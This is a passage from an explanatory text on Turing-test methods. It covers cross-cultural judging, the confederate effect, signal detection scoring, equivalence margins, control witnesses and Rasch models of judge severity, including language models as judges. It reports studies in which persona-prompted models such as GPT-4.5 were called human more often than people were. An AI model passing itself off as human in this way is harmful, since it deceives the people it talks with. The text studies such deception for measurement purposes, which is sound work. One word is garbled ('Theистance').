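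Participants in each country judged texts and voices in their own language, so both the judges and the machine differed between countries. Germans classified 59% of the voices correctly, compared with 51% for Americans and 52% for Chinese participants. Frank and colleagues suspect that the German voice generator was worse, because its recordings sounded noisy and robotic. The accuracy figures alone therefore don't show that Germans are better at telling human voices from generated ones.

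The texts were short news articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. English made up about 94% of the documents in its training data and Chinese less than 0.2%. Judges' accuracy was 51.5% for English, 54.5% for German and 52.5% for Chinese, so the machine was not easy to spot even in a language that made up little of its training data. The Finnish test had the same result with long conversations four years later.

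### People taken for machines

Tests compare the machine with human witnesses, whom judges often mistake for machines. Judges did so in 33% of Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party games with human witnesses, and for 13% of the English and 30% of the Chinese recordings of people in Li and colleagues' study. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* calls this the confederate effect, after "confederate", an older name for a human witness. Its frequency is easy to measure, but most explanations for it are anecdotes about individual conversations.

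The best-known story comes from the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991. Shieber, a referee there, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that three of the ten judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was talking about Shakespeare, for a computer. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted only two. Only one judge's reason is on record, namely that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

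The rules probably contributed, because each witness could discuss only one topic and Clay had no chance to show ignorance of anything else. The other human witness, Lisette Gozo, talked about women's clothing and was rated the most human of all. With only two people, nobody can separate the effect of the topic from that of the person. The case shows that expertise can make someone seem like a machine, but not how often it does.

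Warwick and Shah, in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, describe conversations from five-minute tests at Bletchley Park in England in 2012. In one, the witness mentioned Tom and Barbara, a couple from the British television comedy *The Good Life*. The judge didn't recognise the names and decided that the witness was definitely a machine. The witness was Kevin Warwick himself, and none of his six judges classified him as human. In another conversation, a machine talked about an obscure music group that the judge didn't know, and the judge decided that this witness was definitely human. An unfamiliar reference can therefore make a witness seem more or less human, and a tester can't predict which way the judge will err just from knowing that judge and witness come from different places.

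Some human witnesses make themselves hard to recognise as human. One at Bletchley Park told the judge that they had no name, no plans for the weekend and no memory of ever going to school or working. The organisers had asked witnesses to be themselves but keep their identity private, and this person may have taken the request too far. Hill points out in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?* that commentators have paid little attention to what the human should be told. People from different cultures may also understand "be yourself" differently when a stranger asks personal questions. Organisers should publish written instructions that cover these matters, including whether witnesses may lie, refuse a maths problem or say nothing. Otherwise, two tests with the same machine may not be comparable.

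The evidence on formal writing is better. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed American adults press releases supposedly by freelance writers. People had written all of the texts, but the researchers made half of them wordier and replaced common words with rare ones, such as "affable" for "friendly". These changes clearly increased suspicion that the writer had used AI in two of the three experiments (p < 0.001). In the experiment that compared male and female writers, they mainly increased suspicion of men.

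Overall, 42% of readers in the gender experiment suspected male writers and 35% suspected female ones (p = 0.037). Race made no significant difference. In the nationality experiment (272 participants), 42% suspected writers with East Asian names and photos, and 35% suspected writers who appeared to be white Americans. This difference was significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.029) but not in one that also included writing style (p = 0.261).

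That doesn't mean style explains the difference, because every reader saw both styles with both kinds of name. The larger analysis also allowed the effect of nationality to vary with style, which probably made the estimate less precise. The evidence for an effect of nationality is therefore weak, but the study doesn't rule one out.

Kadoma and colleagues varied what readers believed about the writer and kept the writing comparable. In an ordinary Turing test, the judge sees no name or photo, but word choice may reveal that someone is writing in a second language. A textbook phrase might make the writer seem like a machine, while a grammatical mistake might make them seem human to judges who believe machines don't make any. Autistic and other neurodivergent people who write formally or very literally may also attract suspicion, but the study did not test this.

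A tester can measure such effects by including human witnesses of each kind and reporting how often judges call each group human. If judges call 80% of native writers and 60% of non-native writers human, the machine's result depends on the mix of witnesses. Leaving out the non-native writers would raise the human standard, but the result would no longer apply to a forum where many members write in a second language.

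### A crossed design

Changing one part of the test at a time shows which part matters. Suppose the forum has members in Dublin and Singapore who all write in English. The operator recruits judges and human witnesses in both cities and runs three-party games with every combination. Quill always claims to come from the same city as the human witness. These are invented results for how often judges pick the human:

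| | Human witness from Dublin | Human witness from Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in Dublin | 75% | 60% |
| Judges in Singapore | 62% | 73% |

Judges in the two cities are equally accurate overall, at 67.5%, and the two groups of witnesses are almost equally easy to recognise. What matters is whether judge and witness come from the same city. The effect of matching is the average of the two matched cells minus the average of the two mixed ones:

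(75 + 73) / 2 − (60 + 62) / 2 = 13 points

Judges would have been right 75% of the time in a test held only in Dublin, and 73% in one held only in Singapore. The operator might have concluded that location doesn't matter, although mixed conversations are normal on the forum and judges are right in only 61% of them. By the formula for comparing two groups of judges, the operator would need about 200 matched and 200 mixed games to detect a gap of this size reliably, or more if each judge plays several games.

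Language is harder to vary because few people in Dublin can chat in Mandarin, and those who can may be unusual in other ways. The design doesn't need every combination of city and language, however. Many people in Singapore can use both English and Mandarin, so the operator could have the same judges and witnesses there play some games in each.

The sociological imitation games that Collins and colleagues developed offer another way to separate language from culture. The Finnish Somalis who tried to pass as majority Finns had grown up in Finland, so a lack of Finnish is unlikely to be the main reason they struggled. Researchers can also run the same game in another community or country, and Segersven and Henttonen have made their platform public for this purpose.

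| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Judges in Dublin and Singapore read the same transcripts | The difference between the judge pools |
| The same judges meet human witnesses from both cities | How recognisable each group of people is to those judges |
| Matched games against mixed games | The effect of judge and witness sharing a culture |
| The same bilingual people play in English and Mandarin | The effect of language, including the machine's fluency |
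| Machine and human pass rates with the same judges and language, in a two-party test | How far the machine is from people under those conditions |
| One country, one language | None of these separately, because judges, witnesses, language and the machine's fluency all change together when the test moves elsewhere |

If the operator has the budget for only one comparison, shared transcripts are the cheapest option. Judges in both cities read the same conversations, so neither the machine nor the human witnesses can behave differently for the two groups. But the judges can't ask their own questions. A judge from Dublin, for example, couldn't ask about the bus to the campus, which might have been their best question.

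## Scoring verdicts and deciding whether a machine has passed

Once the forum's operator has verdicts from Dublin and Singapore, they need to score them and decide whether Quill passed. The usual scores are the judges' accuracy and the share of games in which they call the machine human. Both can change when judges become more suspicious, even if they get no better at telling machines from people. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates skill from suspicion. Many researchers pass a machine if judges do not do significantly better than chance, but in a small test this often passes a machine that judges can detect.

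### Separating sensitivity from leaning

In signal detection theory, each witness gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is, and the judge answers "machine" when the impression is above some cutoff. The hit rate is the share of machines that the judge calls machines. The false alarm rate is the share of people that the judge calls machines. Sensitivity and leaning are then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

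c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Theистance d′ separates the average impression that machines give from the average impression that people give. The value of c shows how far the judge's cutoff is from the point halfway between those averages. A positive c means the judge wants more evidence before answering "machine", and so leans towards "human".

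*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that some authors leave out the minus sign in c, which reverses its meaning. Counting correctly identified people as hits also reverses it, so testers should state which conventions they used.

In "Human or Not?", the two-minute online game, Jannai and colleagues found that players called 60% of bots and 27% of people bots. This gives

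d′ = 0.253 − (−0.613) ≈ 0.87

c = −½ (0.253 − 0.613) ≈ 0.18

So the players had some ability to tell bots from people, and leaned towards "human". Now imagine players with the same d′ who lean equally far towards "machine", with a c of −0.18:

| | Actual players | Equally able but more suspicious players |
|---|---|---|
| Bots called human | 40% | 27% |
| People called human | 73% | 60% |
| Accuracy if half the partners are bots | 66.5% | 66.5% |
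| Accuracy if three quarters are bots | 63% | 70% |

The bots' pass rate falls from 40% to 27%, although nobody became better at the task. Accuracy stays the same here if half the partners are bots, but if most are bots, the suspicious players seem more skilled. A strong lean towards either verdict lowers accuracy even with an even mix, which is why Ruth was right 32 times out of 40 and Marta only 29, with almost the same d′.

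Disagreement between judges has also been a problem in medicine. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 a radiologist pointed out that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. This seemed mysterious until researchers found that some of the disagreement came from radiologists' differing tendencies to favor one answer over another.

A tester should compare c between groups of judges only when they faced the same machine. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, judges called people human in 66% of games, GPT-4 with its best prompt in 49.7% and ELIZA in 22%. These rates give a d′ of 0.42 and a c of 0.20 for GPT-4, and a d′ of 1.18 and a c of −0.18 for ELIZA. Both calculations use the same verdicts on people. The judges seem to lean towards "human" with GPT-4 and towards "machine" with ELIZA only because c is measured from the halfway point between people and the machine, and that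 point moves when the machine is easier to spot.

### When d′ can mislead

The formulas assume that impressions of people and of machines follow normal curves with the same spread, which may not be true. According to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, impressions in detection experiments often vary more when the target is present than when it is absent. In a Turing test, the people may well vary more than the machine, since they are many individuals and the machine is one model with one persona.

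If impressions of people vary more than impressions of the machine, a judge's d′ changes with how readily the judge answers "machine". Suppose they vary 1.5 times as much. A judge who correctly identifies the machine 69% of the time might have a d′ of 0.83. If the same judge becomes more cautious about answering "machine" and identifies it only 31% of the time, d′ falls to 0.50, even though the judge's ability hasn't changed.

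Confidence ratings can reveal this problem, while plain "human" or "machine" answers can't. A tester can count only very confident "machine" verdicts as "machine", then add the fairly confident ones, and so on, to see how the same judges perform at several cutoffs. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* recommends a measure that uses such data and allows the spreads to differ. Most of the tests above already collect confidence ratings, so this takes little extra work.

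A judge who sees only a few machines may catch them all, which makes the hit rate 1 and z infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of machines, and likewise 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of people. With few games, this correction largely determines the result. A judge with a perfect record gets a d′ of 1.35 after one machine and one person, but almost 4 after 20 of each.

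Jones and Bergen used this correction to rescore the judges in their 2023 test. Knowledge of language models had predicted accuracy, but neither it nor any other attribute predicted d′ (all p > 0.1). The original effect may have come partly from judges' tendency to favor one verdict. But 88% of participants had played fewer than four games, so the individual d′ values were probably too noisy to reveal much about differences between judges.

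Combining everyone's verdicts before calculating d′ avoids the infinite values but usually makes judges look less sensitive than they are. Marta and Idris each have a d′ of about 1.6, but combining their verdicts gives only 1.2 because the two judges are biased in opposite directions. The d′ of 0.87 for "Human or Not?" combines the verdicts of over a million players, so the typical player was probably somewhat better.

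### Wins above chance

In a three-party test, the judge compares two impressions and picks the witness who seems less like a machine. The difference between two impressions varies more than a single impression does, by a factor of √2, so

d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

A judge with a d′ of 0.87 should therefore be right in 73% of three-party games, but in at most 67% of two-party games with an even mix of witnesses. Accuracy in the two formats can't be compared directly.

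GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of its games in the five-minute test by Jones and Bergen, so judges were right in 27%. Since z(0.27) is −0.613, d′ is about −0.87, which is as far below zero as the players' result in "Human or Not?" was above it. The judges distinguished GPT-4.5 from people but usually labeled it as the human, so reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the human in 73% of games.

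The same thing can happen in a two-party test. The transcript readers in the 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues judged GPT-4o with an informal persona to be human 84% of the time and real people to be human 73% of the time, which gives a d′ of −0.38. The machine passes by both usual thresholds, 50% and the rate for real people, yet the readers did not judge it the same way they judged people.

Jones and Bergen accept that a machine that does significantly better than people might seem to have failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person would often beat another. On this view, a machine needs only to seem more human than most of the people it is compared with. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played a slangy young introvert.

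This is a reasonable defence of the word "pass", since nobody would conclude that a charming student was a machine because she won 73% of her games. But it depends on evidence that some people do win that often, and each person was a witness in only four games, which is too few to tell. A tester could find out by having some people play as many games as the machine. Until then, the 73% counts against a claim that judges can't tell the machine from people.

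### Undecided verdicts

Sociologists who run imitation games usually report the identification ratio, which the Finnish researchers also used in *Cultural Competence in Context*:

IR = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided)

The ratio is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of verdicts. It runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. If nobody is undecided, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives 0.5. An undecided verdict counts only in the total, which pulls the ratio towards 0 and has the same effect as counting the verdict as half right. The final ratio of 0.03 in the Finnish test corresponds to an accuracy of 51%.

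Counting undecided verdicts this way is fairer than dropping them, because a judge who can't decide has failed to identify the machine. But the ratio can hide important differences. Ten right verdicts, 2 wrong and 24 undecided give 0.22, and so do 20 right, 12 wrong and 4 undecided. In the first case, most judges can't decide, but a few seem to know what to look for. A tester should therefore publish all three counts.

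The ratio also depends on how readily judges admit doubt, since the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided. Suppose judges in two countries are right in 70% of their decided verdicts, but one group is undecided 10% of the time and the other 40%. Their ratios are 0.36 and 0.24. The machine seems harder to detect in the second country, but people there may just use the confidence scale differently. To check, the tester can ask every judge to pick a witness, however unsure they are, and calculate plain accuracy as well.

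### Why failing to beat chance is not enough

Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that their model would pass if the judges' final ratio did not differ significantly from 0. The mean was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.97 across 36 judges. The standard error is 0.97 / √36 = 0.16, and the 95% confidence interval is

0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.16, or about −0.30 to 0.36

That is an accuracy of 35% to 68%. The result is compatible with judges who can't identify the machine at all and with judges who identify it two times out of three. It also fits the result for GPT-4.5 without a persona, which judges in the American tests identified in 64% of games.

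A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if judges were guessing. With only 36 verdicts, few results are surprising enough to count as significant. If judges could identify a machine in 60% of games, it would still pass a test of this size about four times out of five. Under this rule, a machine is more likely to pass in a small or careless study, because fewer judges and less attentive ones both make a significant result less likely. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* describes this as a well-known problem in experimental design, because critics can always answer that the researchers didn't look hard enough.

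The individual rounds of the Finnish test provide better evidence. The judges' average ratio over their rounds was −0.03. The standard deviation was only 0.53 because each judge's score combined about five verdicts. The 95% interval is −0.21 to 0.15, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 40% to 57%. So judges were probably not much better than chance at picking the human from one pair of answers. Their ability to do so after a whole conversation is much less certain.

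### Choosing a margin in advance

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the judges' accuracy is close to chance. Before collecting data, the tester decides what range counts as close enough, for example 40% to 60%. The machine passes only if the data rule out both an accuracy of 60% or more and an accuracy of 40% or less, each at the 5% level. The whole 90% confidence interval must therefore lie inside that range. A small study has a wide interval, so it usually ends without a verdict rather than with a pass.

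Jones and Bergen did not set a margin, but their counts can illustrate the method. The table combines the students and Prolific workers for the five-minute games:

| Machine | Win rate | 90% interval | d′ | Result with a margin of 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, 5 minutes | 73% | 68% to 77% | −0.9 | Distinguishable, with the wrong label |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 59% | 53% to 66% | −0.3 | Inconclusive |
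| LLaMA-3.1 with persona, 5 minutes | 56% | 51% to 61% | −0.2 | Inconclusive |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona, 15 minutes | 56% | 49% to 62% | −0.2 | Inconclusive |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions, 5 minutes | 36% | 29% to 42% | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| ELIZA, 5 minutes | 23% | 17% to 29% | 1.0 | Distinguishable |
| ELIZA, 15 minutes | 17% | 11% to 23% | 1.4 | Distinguishable |

None of the machines meets this standard of indistinguishability. The models with a persona fail it because their win rates may be too high. A tester who cares only about deception can drop the upper limit and test whether the win rate is reliably above 40%. Every model with a persona passes this test, and passing it is stronger evidence than a win rate that is "not significantly below chance".

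The combined figures still hide a difference between judge pools. Among the students alone, LLaMA-3.1 with a persona won 45% of its games, with an interval of 37% to 53%, which does not meet even the one-sided standard.

With the same margin, the Finnish final verdicts are inconclusive, since the 90% interval for accuracy runs from 38% to 65%. The verdicts from individual rounds would pass, with an interval of 41% to 56%. But a margin chosen after seeing the results proves little, because it is easy to pick one that gives the desired answer.

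The right margin depends on the decision. If the forum's operator would label chatbots only if members missed them in at least 40% of games, then an accuracy of 60% is the natural limit. A claim that judges can't tell the machine from people needs a narrower margin, and a narrower margin needs many more games. If the machine truly is indistinguishable, the number of independent games needed for an 80% chance of showing it is about

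n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / margin²

Showing that a pass rate is within 10 percentage points of 50% takes about 215 games, and showing that it is within 5 points takes about 860. In a two-party test, the margin should apply to d′ or to the gap between the pass rates of the machine and of real people. If it applied to a pass rate of 50%, judges' leaning toward one verdict would again affect the result.

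### Control witnesses

Narrow intervals don't help if the judges weren't trying, because any machine will pass an equivalence test if enough judges click at random. A control witness, a machine that competent judges ought to catch, guards against this. ELIZA was the control in Jones and Bergen's tests and in the 2025 transcript study, where readers caught it 88% of the time.

ELIZA is a limited control, because identifying it as a machine shows only that judges can notice a very large difference. Mistakes about ELIZA can also come from beliefs about modern AI instead of a lack of attention. Some judges picked it as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from AI, and in 2023 some thought it was too bad to be a current system. GPT-4o with minimal instructions did no better than ELIZA, at 21%.

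A tester should add a control that is harder to identify as a machine. If the margin ends at 60% accuracy, a useful control is a model that earlier judges identified in about 65% or 70% of games. If the new judges can't identify it, the test probably can't detect the differences the margin is supposed to exclude. Replacing the machine with a second person in some games also helps, because it shows how much win rates vary between real people. The argument about GPT-4.5 lacks this evidence.

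The Finnish test had no control witness, so its chance-level result is harder to interpret. Judges who relied on language did significantly worse than the others, which is some indirect evidence that the judges were paying attention, because random clicking wouldn't produce that pattern.

### Several verdicts from one judge

All these intervals are too narrow if the tester treats repeated verdicts from one judge as independent. In the Finnish rounds, the judges' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.53, compared with the roughly 0.42 expected if each judge's rounds had been independent. That suggests a correlation of about 0.2 between two rounds by the same judge, so the 178 rounds contain about as much information as 100 independent ones. Some of this correlation is expected, because each judge faced the same human witness throughout.

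Segersven and Henttonen dealt with this by giving each judge one score and testing whether the average differed from 0. The intervals above for the Finnish test also use one score per judge. This method is simple and works well when judges give similar numbers of verdicts. A more flexible option is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much judges differ and widens the intervals to match. It can also estimate sensitivity and leaning for the whole group without calculating a separate d′ for judges who played only two or three games.

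Repeated play also affects the average. If every game counts equally, someone who plays fifty times has fifty times the influence of someone who plays once, and frequent players may be better judges. In the 2023 test, accuracy rose with the number of games a judge had played. GPT-4 with one prompt passed in 43% of judges' first games but 31% of games overall. The first-game rate comes from only 87 games, but it is closer to what the forum's operator needs to know about members who have never knowingly met a chatbot.

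Verdicts on the same witness are also not independent. If four judges question the same evasive person and all get it wrong, their mistakes are not four separate pieces of evidence about the machine. Judges who read the same transcript can be misled by the same things in it. The 2025 transcript study collected 2,500 verdicts from 50 students, with about four verdicts on each transcript. If verdicts by the same student had a correlation of 0.1, the 2,500 would be equivalent to about 420 independent verdicts, and fewer after allowing for the shared transcripts.

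## Estimating each judge's severity and how many judges are needed

Verdicts from one judge resemble each other because every judge has habits. Testers can allow for this by widening the margins of error, but with enough verdicts from each judge they can also measure the habits and correct for some of them. The methods come largely from educational testing, where a candidate's grade depends partly on who marks the essay. The many-facet Rasch model estimates how severe each judge is and adjusts the witnesses' scores accordingly. Testers can use generalizability theory to estimate how many judges they need. Both methods usually rely on comparisons between judges' scores, so they don't show whether the judges are right.

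### The main rater effects

A rater effect is a systematic pattern in scores that comes from the judge rather than from what is judged. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, cover severity, central tendency, halo and randomness, as well as judges who are harsher on some witnesses than on others. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, gives a similar list and says researchers generally consider severity the most widespread and damaging effect. Drift, a change in a judge's standard over time, is also a rater effect.

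| Rater effect | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Gives lower scores than other judges | Idris seldom answers "human", even about people |
| Central tendency | Avoids the ends of a rating scale | A judge rates every witness 3, 4 or 5 out of 7 |
| Halo | Lets one impression affect ratings of separate qualities | A judge who likes a witness's jokes also rates its spelling as humanlike |
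| Inconsistency | Applies no stable standard | Hana changes 6 of her 20 verdicts when she rereads the transcripts |
| Drift | Changes standard as the test goes on | A judge becomes more suspicious with every game |

Central tendency and halo arise only when judges use rating scales. The others also affect plain "human" or "machine" verdicts.

Drift is hard to detect in human judges. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, found that their method had a better than even chance of detecting practice or fatigue only when the effect was very large. AI judges are easier to check because they can score the same material repeatedly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays. Replacing one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with the next lowered the scores by an average of 133 points out of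 1,000. Rescoring 20 fixed essays would have detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. A tester with human judges can similarly include a few fixed transcripts in every session, as long as the judges don't recognise them.

### Splitting a verdict into witness, judge and question

The original Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, compares a person's ability with the difficulty of a test question. The many-facet version adds other influences, such as the judge. For a two-party test it becomes

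logit(probability of "human") = witness's humanlikeness − judge's severity − question's difficulty

All three terms are in logits. A question is difficult if witnesses who answer it tend to seem less human. Only differences between the terms affect the prediction, so the tester usually sets the average severity and the average difficulty to 0.

Suppose a new version of Quill has a humanlikeness of 0.6 and gets a question of average difficulty. With a lenient judge, whose severity is −0.8, the logit is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the judge calls Quill human 80% of the time. With a severe judge at +0.8, the logit is −0.2 and the rate falls to 45%.

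A rating scale needs an extra term for each step between neighbouring answers:

ln(probability of answer k / probability of answer k − 1) = humanlikeness − severity − difficulty − threshold k

The threshold is the point where the two neighbouring answers are equally likely. A scale might offer the answers "definitely machine", "probably machine", "probably human" and "definitely human", with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. A judge of average severity would give Quill those four answers with probabilities of 3%, 27%, 49% and 20%. The judge at +0.8 would be most likely to answer "probably machine", with a probability of 45%.

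In a three-party test, severity cancels out, which leaves only the difference in humanlikeness, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

### When the raw ranking is wrong

Differences in judges' severity distort results most when witnesses meet different mixes of judges. Suppose the forum's operator compares Quill with another invented machine, Wren, over 50 games each, but Quill happens to meet mostly severe judges and Wren mostly lenient ones.

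| | Quill called human | Wren called human |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges (severity −0.8) | 8 of 10 games (80%) | 28 of 40 games (70%) |
| Severe judges (severity +0.8) | 18 of 40 games (45%) | 3 of 10 games (30%) |
| All games | 26 of 50 (52%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Estimate for a judge of average severity | 65% | 50% |

Wren has the higher overall pass rate, although both kinds of judge call Quill human more often. The many-facet Rasch model puts Quill at about 0.6 logits and Wren at about 0, correctly ranking Quill higher. The last row converts those values back into pass rates. Psychometricians call these adjusted rates fair averages or fair scores.

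Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a Council of Europe guide for language examiners, describes a real test of German in which eighteen trained specialists marked essays by 307 candidates. One candidate's essay went to the two most severe raters, and its average mark of 4.33 rounded to level 4. The fair score was 4.84, which would have put the candidate at level 5, the highest. Despite their training, the raters differed in severity by up to 4.6 logits, almost a third of the range in the candidates' proficiency.

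Randomly assigning judges works better than adjusting for their severity, because it makes such lopsided mixes unlikely and doesn't depend on a statistical model. Adjustment also requires many verdicts from each judge. With n plain verdicts, the standard error of a judge's severity is at least 2/√n logits. Each judge played four games in Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party test. In a two-party format, four games would give a standard error of at least 1 logit, which is larger than the difference between an average judge and the severe one in the example. After 40 games it would be about 0.3, which is small enough to be useful.

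### Judges have to share witnesses

The adjustment worked because lenient and severe judges had questioned both machines. If judges in Dublin questioned only Quill and judges in Singapore only Wren, adding 1 logit to both the severity of every Dublin judge and Quill's humanlikeness would leave every predicted verdict unchanged. The verdicts therefore couldn't show whether Quill is unconvincing or the Dublin judges are severe.

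A linked design prevents this by connecting all the judges through shared witnesses, directly or through other judges, so not every judge has to assess every witness. In the German test, only two raters marked each essay, but one extra rater also marked two of the essays marked by each of the other 17, which allowed a direct comparison of all 18.

Links are easy to make for machines, since every judge can talk to the same model with the same instructions, but harder for human witnesses, who may each meet only a few judges. The operator could have every judge read the same set of transcripts, some with human witnesses and some with machines. One or two shared transcripts would make the calculation possible, but misreading even one could distort the comparison between the groups.

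Linking two groups of judges through a shared witness also assumes that the witness seems equally humanlike to both. If judges in Singapore can't hear what is wrong with Quill's Dublin persona, the model will overestimate their leniency. Human witnesses from several places are a safer link than a single machine.

### Checking the judges against the model

After estimating the model, the tester can compare each verdict with the probability that the model gave it. The most common check, called infit, is

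infit = sum of squared differences between actual and expected scores / sum of the variances the model expects

A value near 1 means the judge's verdicts vary about as much as the model predicts. Higher values suggest an erratic judge or one with an unusual standard. Lower values mean the judge is more predictable than expected, perhaps because of a halo effect or because two judges conferred. Researchers often accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, though some prefer 0.7 to 1.3. A related statistic, outfit, gives more weight to rare, very surprising verdicts.

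Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for detecting central tendency. An alternative is to estimate separate thresholds for each judge, since widely spaced thresholds mean that the judge needs very strong evidence to use the ends of the scale.

Another check, the separation ratio, divides the true spread of the judges' severities by the typical error in measuring them. In the German test it was 6.4, enough to distinguish almost nine levels of severity among the 18 raters. The corresponding reliability was 0.98, which is undesirable here because it means that the raters clearly differed in severity. The same statistic should be high for witnesses.

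### Severity is not sensitivity

Four of the invented judges, Ruth, Owen, Marta and Idris, each gave 20 verdicts on people and 20 on the original Quill. Fitting the many-facet Rasch model to those 160 verdicts gives these results:

| Judge | "Human" verdicts on people, in logits | "Human" verdicts on Quill, in logits | Gap | Estimated severity | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.4 | −1.4 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
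| Owen | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Marta | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Idris | 0 | −2.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Marta and Idris behave much as the model assumes. They differ by the same amount on people and on Quill, so a single severity value describes each of them well. But Ruth and Owen get the same severity because each answered "human" 20 times out of 40, even though Ruth can tell people from machines and Owen barely can. The model has no term for this difference, which matters most in a Turing test.

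Owen's infit of 1.4 is a warning, although it falls within the wider of the two ranges. He stands out only because the other three judges are better. If every judge were like Owen, the model would estimate a small gap between people and Quill, and all the verdicts would fit the model well. Judges who were all guessing could therefore get excellent fit statistics.

Agreement has the same weakness. The two severe raters who marked the candidate down in the German test had one of the highest rates of agreement in the study because they were about equally severe. Eckes distinguishes between comparing raters with one another and comparing them with an outside standard. Essay examiners have to construct that standard, usually by having experts agree on model scores. In a Turing test, the tester already has it because they know which witnesses are people, so it makes sense to report each judge's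 sensitivity along with their severity.

### Correcting human labels

Developers often train AI systems on ratings from small groups of hired workers. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used the many-facet Rasch model to reanalyse ratings from an OpenAI project on summarising news articles. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models trained in different ways. They gave separate scores from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

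One rater was unusually severe and reluctant to use the ends of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that developers who rely on raw averages might choose the wrong system.

That could well happen, but this reanalysis is weak evidence that it did. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source of summaries because they couldn't estimate one model for all the sources. Separate fits don't guarantee a common zero point, so they are a poor basis for ranking the sources. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount. The new order may be due as much to the separate fits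 as to the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept. The finding about the unusual rater is more secure, and a project manager could act on it by checking that person's work.

### AI judges on the same scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the model to language models acting as judges. They started with 50,070 social media comments that more than 11,000 people had rated for hate speech. The people answered ten survey questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models answered the same questions.

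In this study, severity means reluctance to choose the more hateful answer. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they labelled comments as hateful more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (r = 0.52). Reversing the order of the questions also made some models more severe. It nearly halved the odds that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B would choose the next more hateful answer.

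The study also shows that judges can agree closely while using a faulty rating scale. On the question about violence, the nine models had an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.758, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the thresholds between the five answers were in the wrong order. In a working scale, each step up requires a more hateful comment than the last. When thresholds are out of order, at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice, so the scale has fewer usable steps than it appears to. The questions about dehumanisation and genocide had the same problem. The fault may lie partly in the questions, since the scale also worked better for human raters when researchers reduced all three questions to two answers each. A tester who asks judges to rate humanlikeness from 1 to 7 should check the thresholds and merge any answers that don't work.

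Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared eight people with 17 language models as judges of 1,600 news summaries. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the AI ratings. The two Rasch models' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of only 0.37. To estimate how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion, such as coherence, they measured how far its ratings were from the Rasch model's predictions. These difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between people and AI. The AI judges had particular trouble deciding whether a summary was consistent with the article, while the people had more trouble with coherence.

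Some of the mismatch in quality rankings comes from weak judges. When only the three human experts and the seven largest language models were included, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for difficulty stayed at 0.09. So even when AI judges rank material much as experts do, the cases they find hard poorly predict which cases people find hard.

The AI judges also looked more reliable, at 0.95 compared with 0.86 for the people. Most of that gap would be expected from averaging 17 judges instead of eight. Reliability shows only that a panel would give similar scores again. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, while their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Asking the same model again made its scores more stable but didn't make them as accurate as a second trained human's.

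### Should the data fit the model?

When judges like Owen don't fit the model, statisticians disagree about what to change. Supporters of the Rasch approach keep the model and question the data. They want a scale on which a witness's position doesn't depend on which judges it met, and a judge's severity doesn't depend on which witnesses they met. The model's simple additive form makes this possible only if the data fit. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the judges or the construct, and think that adjusting the model to remove it would hide the problem.

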